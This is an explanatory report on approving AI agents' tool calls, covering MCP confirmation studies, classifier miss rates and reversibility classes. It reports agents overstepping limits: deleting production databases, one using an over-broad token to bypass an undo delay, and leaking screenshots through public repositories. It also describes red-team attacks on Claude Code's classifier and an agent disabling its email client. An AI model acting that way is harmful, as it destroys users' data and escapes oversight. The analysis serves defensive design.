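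Coding agents therefore examine the command itself. CodeBuddy splits a chained command into its parts and runs it without asking the user only if the rules allow every part. If the user has allowed all commands that begin with `git`, a program for tracking changes to code, the agent can run `git status` freely but needs approval for `git status && rm *`, which also deletes files.

The danger of a tool call may depend on what it acts on and where it sends data, not just on the command. Claude Code's classifier lets the agent delete jobs that it created earlier in the session, but blocks it from deleting most things it didn't create unless the user has named them. According to Anthropic, uploading code can be routine if it goes to the team's private repository but a leak if the same code goes to a public one. The group that maintains MCP's hints is considering whether some of them should be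 set for each call instead of for the whole tool.

### Servers and hosts that leave it to each other

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a person gets the chance to stop a destructive tool call. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

For the servers, they read the source code of 1,000 repositories listed in MCP's official registry: the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. A search program flagged 1,995 tools as possibly destructive. Two AI models classified a sample of 366, with a third settling their disagreements, and found 269 to be destructive. Two people checked 60 of the classifications and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58. The models also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, which showed that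 the search had missed 83% of the destructive tools. The estimates below account for these missed tools.

| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
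| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The first two rows together mean that about 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a margin of error from 82% to 95%. The split between those rows is much less certain.

When the model can supply a confirmation itself, the confirmation is usually an extra input such as `confirm=true`. Requiring this input may make the model reconsider, but it doesn't involve a person. Yao and colleagues told agents to delete a note from a test server that required it. In the coding agent opencode and in four toolkits for building agents, the model filled in the input and deleted the note, and no one saw an approval prompt.

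Few servers use elicitation, and most of those don't require an answer. By default, 168 tools from 19 of the repositories request confirmation from the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the request, 130 of these tools still run, either immediately or once the model supplies a confirmation.

Some developers leave out an approval step because they expect the host to provide one, and the instructions for one mapping server state this expectation. Yet 32 of the 41 open-source hosts in the study have no approval step by default. They include 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. Seven hosts, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, ask before ordinary calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the hints to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code uses a classifier. In the other 39 hosts, labelling a tool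 destructive changes nothing. The lack of a default approval step is less alarming in SDKs than in applications, because 12 of the 16 SDKs let developers add one, while people who install a finished application may assume it already has one.

The server and the host application can both fail to ask the user for approval. One server in the registry has a tool that deletes an entire database. The tool asks the user first, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question. The coding agent Cline and the chat application LibreChat neither relay such questions nor ask their own by default, so with either one, the agent could delete the database without the user being asked.

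Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call runs with no approval step. The host prompts for approval in 31.9% and the server does in 2.9%. In the rest, either a classifier decides whether to allow the call or the server rejects it.

The study gives every application equal weight, however many people use it, so 60.7% is not the share of all destructive calls that go unapproved. The figure mostly reflects the 16 out of 25 applications (64%) that never prompt for approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%, though Yao and colleagues had to rely on documentation for those. Users can also change the defaults to require more or fewer approvals. The human check suggested that about 12% of the tools classified as destructive were reversible or harmless.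 On the other hand, the study counts a prompt as approval even if the user clicks yes without reading it.

### The price of asking more often

Yao and colleagues calculated how three changes would affect the 25 applications. In the table, a "harmless" tool is one that the search program flagged as possibly destructive but the models judged not to be destructive.

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user is asked |
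|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a hint marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server refuses unless a person answers its question | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to the user achieves little because so few servers ask any. If servers refuse destructive calls unless the user answers, they prevent every unapproved call but make most destructive tools unusable in most applications. They would also refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the host, because servers can't see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers need to refuse only where nobody has been asked.

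Changing the hosts' defaults is the most effective option that keeps the tools usable, but it would greatly increase the number of unnecessary prompts, which tend to make people less careful. It is hard to say how much a typical user would notice, because the 82.6% counts pairs rather than actual calls. It also leaves out tools that the search program never flagged, such as those with obviously harmless names, which would trigger prompts too if they had no hints.

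Many of these extra prompts come from missing hints. If trusted servers labelled their harmless tools correctly, hosts could skip those prompts without losing any protection. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose hints describe them as safe. Hosts could catch some of them by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, but this would add still more prompts. Counting the destructive tools that the search missed, the unapproved share would be at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

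### Fixed rules

A company that can't have a person review every tool call has to let software make some of the decisions. The simplest method is a fixed rule, which gives the same answer every time and is easy to audit. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM agent that works by writing code. Before the code runs, a separate program scans it for calls to sensitive tools and pauses execution if it finds one. The agent's reasoning doesn't affect the scan. In the paper's demonstration, a reworded request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the scan stops the code from running until a person approves it.

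A rule can miss actions its writer didn't anticipate. Tencent warns that a rule against editing a folder stops CodeBuddy's editing tool but not a Python script that the agent runs from the shell to make the same change. People also write rules that are too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic found that many of these rules covered Python or similar programs, which can run almost anything. Auto mode now sets such rules aside.

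### Effect classes

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon researchers that replaces labels with limits on what a tool's code can do. A tool can affect the world only through "effect classes", such as reading files, writing files or using the network. The system records how far it can undo the effects of each class and computes a tool's tier from the classes that tool uses. For example, a tool that can only read files cannot send them anywhere, regardless of its description.

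Each class also requires a token that only the system can issue. Many tokens set limits, such as which websites the tool may contact. A tool that changes something runs without review if L3M can undo every effect or if tokens limit the reach of every effect. Writing a file qualifies because L3M saves the old version. Uploading code qualifies, even though the upload can't be undone, because a person has already approved the destinations. Shell commands meet neither condition, so L3M reviews every one by default.

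This is much stronger than a hint, but it protects only tools that developers write for the system. An approved destination also doesn't make every message to it safe. An agent allowed to read a password and upload files to a repository can put the password in that repository. By the same logic, a payment tool limited to known suppliers would run without review even if the amount was wrong, unless its token also capped the amount.

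Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 command-line tasks. Without the shell, the agent solved 27.0% of them in at least one of three attempts, compared with 41.7% when it had the shell and no review. They describe the first rate as about two-thirds of the second, but the number of successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18. Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, solved 59.5%.

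A second model judges each call that needs review. The agent can then defend the call, withdraw it or switch to a safer tool, and L3M consults a person only if the two models still disagree. That happened in 2.4% of reviewed shell calls. Since about a quarter of all calls used the shell, a person would have seen roughly six prompts per 1,000 calls. Review added a median of 8.6 seconds per call and didn't noticeably change how many tasks the agent solved. Eisenach and colleagues recorded how the reviews ended but not how many verdicts were wrong, so the small number of prompts doesn't show that the reviewer caught the dangerous calls.

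### Classifiers that replace the user

A classifier can account for circumstances that no rule covers, and it has the best-documented error rates of the three methods. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a bad action. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks them. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases of overstepping from 6.6% to the 17% reported earlier.

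Other tests produced very different results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old code branches and restarting services. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky the environment was.

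| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not measured |
| Stress test with 253 actions | 81% | 19.8% |

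In the stress test, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. Even among those that did, auto mode missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. The test used an older model than the classifier's current default, so auto mode may do better now. Anthropic's 17% is also imprecise, since it represents about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A vague request such as "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Miss rates will therefore probably be higher for users who give vague instructions.

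False alarms matter less than misses because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task, whereas a person might start to ignore repeated false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. With a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000 and block about 40 harmless ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

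Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so differences in the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap. The result is still consistent with the experiment in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

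A classifier's miss rate of several per cent is too high for large, irreversible payments, but deployers can combine methods so that these payments don't depend on a classifier. Claude Code lets a server mark a tool as requiring user interaction. In auto mode, calls to that tool go straight to the user, even if an "allow" rule matches. A bank could mark its payment tool this way and leave its balance tool unmarked. But the mark is Anthropic's addition to MCP, and other hosts may ignore it. To protect customers on any host, the bank's server would have to refuse each large payment until someone approved it on the bank's website.

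## Which actions can really be undone?

Approval matters most before an action that nobody can undo, but it is often hard to tell which actions those are. Undoing an action may not undo its consequences. For example, an undo command may put a file back as it was but do nothing about the people who have already read it. It also helps to distinguish restoring a state, which means putting everything back exactly as it was, from compensating, which means taking a further action that leaves the people affected about as well off as before.

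Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays a supplier twice. If the clerk cancels the second transfer before it leaves the account, the company has restored the earlier state. If the supplier returns the money a week later, that is compensation, because the company went a week without the cash. If the company missed a payment to another supplier that week, the refund doesn't undo the late fee or that supplier's annoyance.

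### Three conditions for restoring a state

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration, all of which must hold:

1. The prior state is on record in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

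An audit log may meet only the first of the three conditions. For example, an agent that revokes a colleague's access may not have permission to restore it, even if the log lists everything the colleague could open.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested rule. The accounts-payable examples are added here.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
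|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act alone | Read an invoice |
| R1: restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify | Edit an internal note that keeps its old versions |
| R2: compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or draw on an approved budget | Book a fare with a small cancellation fee |
| R3: hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access | Ask each time | Delete records that only the IT department can restore |
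| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone | Email a supplier |

If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. A call the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Taken literally, the suggested rules are therefore as strict about harmless emails as IMDA's examples are. But Waghmare and Sufi say reversibility doesn't replace severity, so a company can still allow such emails.

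### Sorting 536 tools

The two researchers applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, using AI to help draft the labels. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. Of the 203 tools that have any effect, more than half are in R4. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because Anthropic counted calls, and agents may use read-only tools far more often than the others. The two studies also define irreversibility differently.

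Waghmare and Sufi then compared their labels with the classes that a host would infer from MCP hints, the yes-or-no labels that servers attach to tools. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 fell into a different class. The hints were stricter for 85 of these and laxer for 33. If a host asked for approval for tools in R2 and above, relying on hints would add prompts for 41 tools and remove them for 20. Ten R4 tools had hints marking them as read-only. No combination of hints can express compensation, so all 13 comparable R2 tools fell into a different class.

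The labels are unreliable. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence. Only 75 ratings matched the draft label, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The review wasn't independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

The match rate of about 51% understates agreement across the registry, because the sample included every tool in the two rarest classes. If the reviewed tools are typical of their classes, about 74% of the whole registry would match. But there was almost no agreement on R1, the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first. Sufi kept only one of the 31 R1 tools in that class and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether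 an outsider might notice the change. Both depend on the deployment, so a company should test the undo in its own systems before copying such labels.

### Undoing one change and erasing another

Even an undo that works perfectly can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi changed a text file as an agent would, then added an edit to represent a colleague's work, and tried three ways of undoing the first change. They got the same results with four versions of the file.

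| Method | The colleague edited another paragraph | The colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy of the whole file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Put back the copy only if nobody has edited the file since | Leaves both edits for a person to sort out | Leaves both edits for a person to sort out |
| Merge, taking out only the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Leaves both edits for a person to sort out |

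The same thing happened in a database when the researchers undid an agent's change. The agent's tool had created a table and someone else had then added a row to it, so deleting the table also deleted that row. The database matched its original state exactly, so an automatic before-and-after comparison would have reported complete success. With Git, the undo command removed a contributor's later change from the project's current history and left the agent's change in place, although the contributor's file survived on disk.

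The three conditions can all hold while an undo destroys a colleague's legitimate work, because a colleague isn't an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi treat protecting later work as a separate requirement. In accounts payable, a clerk who restored last night's supplier register to remove one wrong account number would also erase every correct change made today. The tests used small artificial files and databases, with edits made strictly one after another, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

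### Two deleted databases

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code in February 2026 to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. He had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform started building duplicates of everything.

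While Claude was removing the duplicates, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old file. Claude unpacked it without his noticing, then said that deleting through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". That seemed logical to him, so he didn't stop it. But the old file listed the live systems of his online course platform, so the command deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups.

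Grigorev couldn't see a usable backup, so he bought faster support, which added about 10% to his AWS costs. The support staff found a copy he couldn't see, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Two months later an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, removed the database and its volume-level backups with a single call, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to the account from PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. It found an access token on the user's machine that carried far more authority than the job needed,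 and used it to call Railway's deletion function directly. A customer who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a direct call took effect at once.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that PocketOS at first believed the data could not be recovered. Railway, which keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster, then restored it, apparently in full.

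In both incidents a record of the prior state existed, but neither the agent nor the customer could use it to restore that state. A deployer classifying these deletions beforehand couldn't have counted on a copy they didn't know about. Even after recovery, PocketOS's customers had still lost 30 hours.

Others have been less lucky. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Because dramatic cases get the publicity, we can't use them to estimate what share of deletions are recoverable.

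### What outsiders have seen

An agent can break the third condition during a task that looks trivial. Developers often ask coding agents to change a web page and show "before" and "after" screenshots. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that agents posted these screenshots publicly on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The leak affected more than 300 organisations, and some of the screenshots showed billing records.

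*Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains how AI agents leaked screenshots from private projects. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach an image to a proposed code change. People got round this by dragging the image into a browser, which an agent working in a terminal can't do. So the agents created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them from the private project. The security company Glow, which discovered the leak, found 93% of the cases under employees' personal usernames, where a company checking its own GitHub account wouldn't look.

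Deleting a public repository takes seconds, but it can't remove copies that strangers have made. Setting the tier by task would have missed the danger, since "take a screenshot" sounds read-only. The irreversible step was creating the public repository, and a gate on that step would have caught it.

Such leaks may be common when agents have the means to publish. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. Cyberhaven, the data-security company that ran the test, has a commercial interest in alarming results.

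Fetching a web page can also disclose information, because an agent can put data into the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any call able to send data out as R4 once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in simulated tasks. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action. A simpler rule that paused every write would have caught 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the broader rule added only nine pauses to the simpler rule's 1,895. All 11 additional catches depended on counting web requests as possible leaks, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

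### Messages nobody asked for

A message can be harmful even if it contains no secrets. In December 2025, AI Village, a public experiment that gives agents open-ended goals, told its agents to perform random acts of kindness. The agents took this to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, according to the project's summary in the It's FOSS article *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*. Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, was furious, and other recipients complained. Gizmodo quotes one of the project's creators conceding that Pike had "a strong negative experience".

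Nobody could undo the email once Pike had read it, and an apology from the agent would have been another unwanted message. The agents switched to building an opt-in system, which helped future recipients but not earlier ones.

Agents can also react badly when they try to contain a disclosure. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client entirely, without properly checking that the information was gone. Disabling the client did damage of its own and may not have protected the secret.

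### A chatbot's promise

The third kind of hidden irreversibility is a commitment, such as a contract or a promise that a customer relies on. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of CA$1,630.36, and the airline refused the discount.

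In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt CA$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. It therefore didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract for a company.

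Air Canada could correct the chatbot at any time, but Moffatt had already flown, so the airline could only compensate him.

A German court reached a similar result in 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held two doctors responsible for their website's chatbot, which had wrongly described them as specialists. The court allowed a further appeal.

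A Chinese court, by contrast, ruled for the chatbot's developer. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a chatbot that gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that an AI system can't form the intent behind a binding promise, and that the developer had met its duties through its user agreement and warnings about errors. However, Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own terms to a paying customer, while the Chinese user was asking a general-purpose chatbot about another organization's campus. A company whose agent discusses the company's own prices or refunds seems much closer to Air Canada's position.

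*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that an agent stop before any step that creates a binding commitment, state the consequences and ask for explicit approval. It also recommends that company policy, rather than the model, define those steps for each tool. This suits purchase orders and signatures. It wouldn't have helped Moffatt, because the chatbot made its statement in ordinary conversation, without using a tool. To guard against such statements, a company could limit its chatbot to quoting approved wording on refunds and similar terms.

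### Why price is a poor guide

A spending limit can block actions that are easy to undo and allow ones that are irreversible. Suppose the limit is €500, and the agent wants to book a €1,200 fare that the company can cancel within a day for €30. The limit blocks the booking. The same limit lets the agent email the payroll file to a supplier, because sending the email is free, even though the company can't undo the disclosure of its salaries.

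For purchases, the company should cap the amount it can't get back. For this fare, that amount rises from €30 to €1,200 when the cancellation period ends, so somebody has to notice a wrong booking on the first day. Emails have no equivalent amount, so the rule for them has to depend on the recipient and the contents.

A cancellation can also seem to undo a mistake while leaving someone else worse off. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison discusses an agent that ran a café and often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its mistaken orders. The café may have got its money back, but the suppliers lost time dealing with its mistakes. Willison considers it unethical to run such experiments on people who haven't agreed to them.

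### The value of waiting

Economists have a more general argument for extra caution before irreversible actions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. If more information will arrive later, keeping the area intact has additional value because the decision-maker can still choose either option after learning more. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. It applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

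Suppose the accounts-payable agent proposes to delete an archive of old supplier correspondence, which would save €1,000 in storage. There is a 2% chance that the company will need the archive in a legal dispute, in which case losing it would cost €40,000. An audit in a month will settle whether the archive is needed, and waiting until then would reduce the saving by €80.

| Choice | Calculation | Average gain |
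|---|---|---|
| Delete now | €1,000 − 0.02 × €40,000 | €200 |
| Wait, then delete only if the archive isn't needed | 0.98 × (€1,000 − €80) | about €902 |

Deleting now looks worthwhile on average, but waiting is worth about €700 more. Henry's result describes this mistake. Someone who replaces an uncertain loss with its average and ignores what they will learn later chooses the irreversible option too often.

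In general, let *q* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *B* the benefit of acting and *d* the cost of delay. If waiting will reveal the answer, it is better when

*q*(*L* − *B*) > (1 − *q*)*d*

The left side is what the company gains by avoiding a mistake, and the right side is what it loses by delaying a correct action.

If the audit would reveal nothing, waiting would only waste €80. Similarly, an approval gate before an irreversible action has option value if the clerk will find something out, for example by phoning the supplier. A clerk who approves at a glance, using the same information the agent had, mostly adds delay.

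### Waiting can be irreversible too

Inaction can also close off options. In the archive example, deleting at once becomes the better choice if a month's delay costs more than about €796, which might happen if attackers were copying the archive in the meantime. A supplier's early-payment discount can expire, and a suspicious payment can go out before anyone approves a hold. In such cases, doing nothing is no safer than acting, and the company should compare what it could still undo after each choice.

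Experiments with automatic refusals also suggest that caution has drawbacks. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a way to reverse each action before an agent takes it. An action scores 1 if it has an exact inverse that the gate's designers fully trust, and 0 if it is irreversible. If the agent can only compensate for the action, the score falls in between, depending on how much would be lost. For example, a 10% cancellation fee would give a score of 0.9. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses anything below 0.8.

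Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four weaker models' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks. The two strongest models' scores fell by 0.07 and 0.12 on those tasks, and by more than 0.2 on the shop tasks. The gate refused actions that the agent couldn't reverse, even though a capable agent may have good reason to take them. The scores don't measure harm directly, so the gate may have prevented damage that doesn't show up in them.

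Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's system pauses when something specific is missing, such as an account number or an approval, and tells the agent how to obtain it. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, it blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions. It remained usable in 75% to 92% of the authorised ones, so even a targeted pause interferes with some legitimate work.

### Building in an undo

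A company can avoid part of this trade-off by changing the system so that more actions are reversible. Three techniques are common. Staging collects proposed changes where a person can inspect them before any take effect. Railway's dashboard works this way, and users can discard individual changes before applying the rest. Soft deletion hides data but keeps it for a set time. Delayed sending holds a message or payment briefly so that someone can cancel it. All three could help the accounts-payable agent:

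| Action | What makes it hard to undo | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | The next payment goes to the new account | No payment can use the new details for three working days, and the supplier gets a notice at its old address |
| Pay a bill | The recipient can withdraw the money | The agent schedules the payment for the next working day |
| Email a supplier | The supplier reads it | The message waits 15 minutes in an outbox that the clerk can see |
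| Delete a supplier's record | The data is gone | The system hides the record for 30 days, and the agent can't purge it |

An undo has to cover every route the agent can take. Railway has since extended its dashboard's 48-hour delay to direct calls, and it now also delays deleting backups.

The agent also shouldn't be able to switch the protection off. After his accident, Grigorev turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, but he notes that someone can still remove it from the command line. The protection would stop a careless command, but perhaps not an agent that removes it to finish its task. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, and he keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

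Backups are useful only if somebody can restore them. Grigorev's system now restores the latest backup to a new database every night and runs a simple query on it, so he should learn of a broken backup within a day. For individual changes, software can save the old version just before the agent acts. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, such a copy moves an action into R1 only if the system confirms the copy first. When they made copying fail in their file tests, the system withheld the edit every time. Whoever restores the copy should still check for later changes by other people.

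How long a deleted record should stay recoverable depends on how long people take to notice a mistake. If they notice half of all wrong deletions within two days and 95% within 30, extending the recovery period from two days to 30 cuts permanent losses by 90%. The longer period also requires more storage, and personal data that the company meant to erase stays on its systems for longer.

Delayed sending has a similar weakness. If emails wait in an outbox for fifteen minutes, the clerk can stop a bad one at 10 a.m. but not at 3 a.m. The company could count only working hours towards the delay and have the agent contact someone on call when a message can't wait.

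## How do small permitted actions add up to large harm?

An undo window gives a company a chance to stop one bad email or payment. Large harm can also build up from actions that are each minor enough for the agent to take alone. In accounts payable, this could happen in three ways:

- Scattered errors: the agent misreads an amount here and a due date there, and the small losses add up over the year.
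- A repeated error: a supplier changes its invoice template, and every copy of the agent misreads every invoice that uses it.
- A harmful sequence: the agent reads a payroll file, copies part of it into a report and emails the report to an approved contact. The rules permit each step, but together the steps leak the payroll.

### The same average cost, very different days

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, gets 0.1% of them wrong, and each error costs $50. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Suppose instead that the errors share one cause, so the agent gets everything right on 999 days out of 1,000 and everything wrong on the other.

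| | Independent errors | All actions fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Days with at least one error | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average cost per day | $50 | $50 |
| Cost of a very bad day | $300 or more, about once in 1,700 days | $50,000, about once in 1,000 days |

The break-even rule for human review uses only the average loss per action, so it gives the same result in both cases. That result is sensible when errors are independent, because reviewing every action at $5 each would cost $5,000 a day to save at most $50. The company would do better to audit a sample.

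Errors with a common cause are harder to anticipate. Over 250 working days, the agent has a 78% chance of making no mistakes. If it makes none, the company might conclude that it is safe to relax the limits.

Most agents probably fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two errors and *n* is the number of actions, the variance of the daily cost is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be if errors were independent. For 1,000 actions, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large. The standard deviation, a measure of how far daily costs typically fall from the average, rises from about $50 to $166.

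Insurers also worry about losses that add up. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, but not a thousand or more linked claims arriving together.

### One fault, four million trades

In August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes through a repeated error in ordinary trading software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, reports that a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that filled customer orders by sending out smaller ones. The function had once relied on a counter to stop it, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The server turned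 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, with an average loss of about $115 per trade.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked the limit to anything that could stop new orders. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring tool that did not display the limits or send alerts.

An AI agent can get stuck in a similar way. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial company had an agent reconciling its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to fix the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour and disrupting live transactions. The calls cost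 only about $3 each on average, and nobody had attacked the agent.

### Do copies of a model fail together?

If a model has a flaw, every copy has it, as if Knight had left the old code on all eight servers. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of small open models got the same quiz questions wrong. For ten copies of one model, the correlation between errors was about 0.70. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent agents:

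*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Ten copies count as about 1.4 independent agents, and 1,000 copies would still count as about 1.4. Using different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents count as about 2.2 independent ones.

Buying models from several companies may help less than a deployer hopes, because their errors can be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 568 questions.

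Such figures can overstate how alike the models are. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two unrelated models will agree more than expected if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Similarly, an event that nobody could have foreseen will push every forecaster's error in the same direction. This matters less to a company paying for the errors than to someone who wants to explain the correlation. If every model fails on an unusually confusing batch of invoices, the company still takes the losses all at once.

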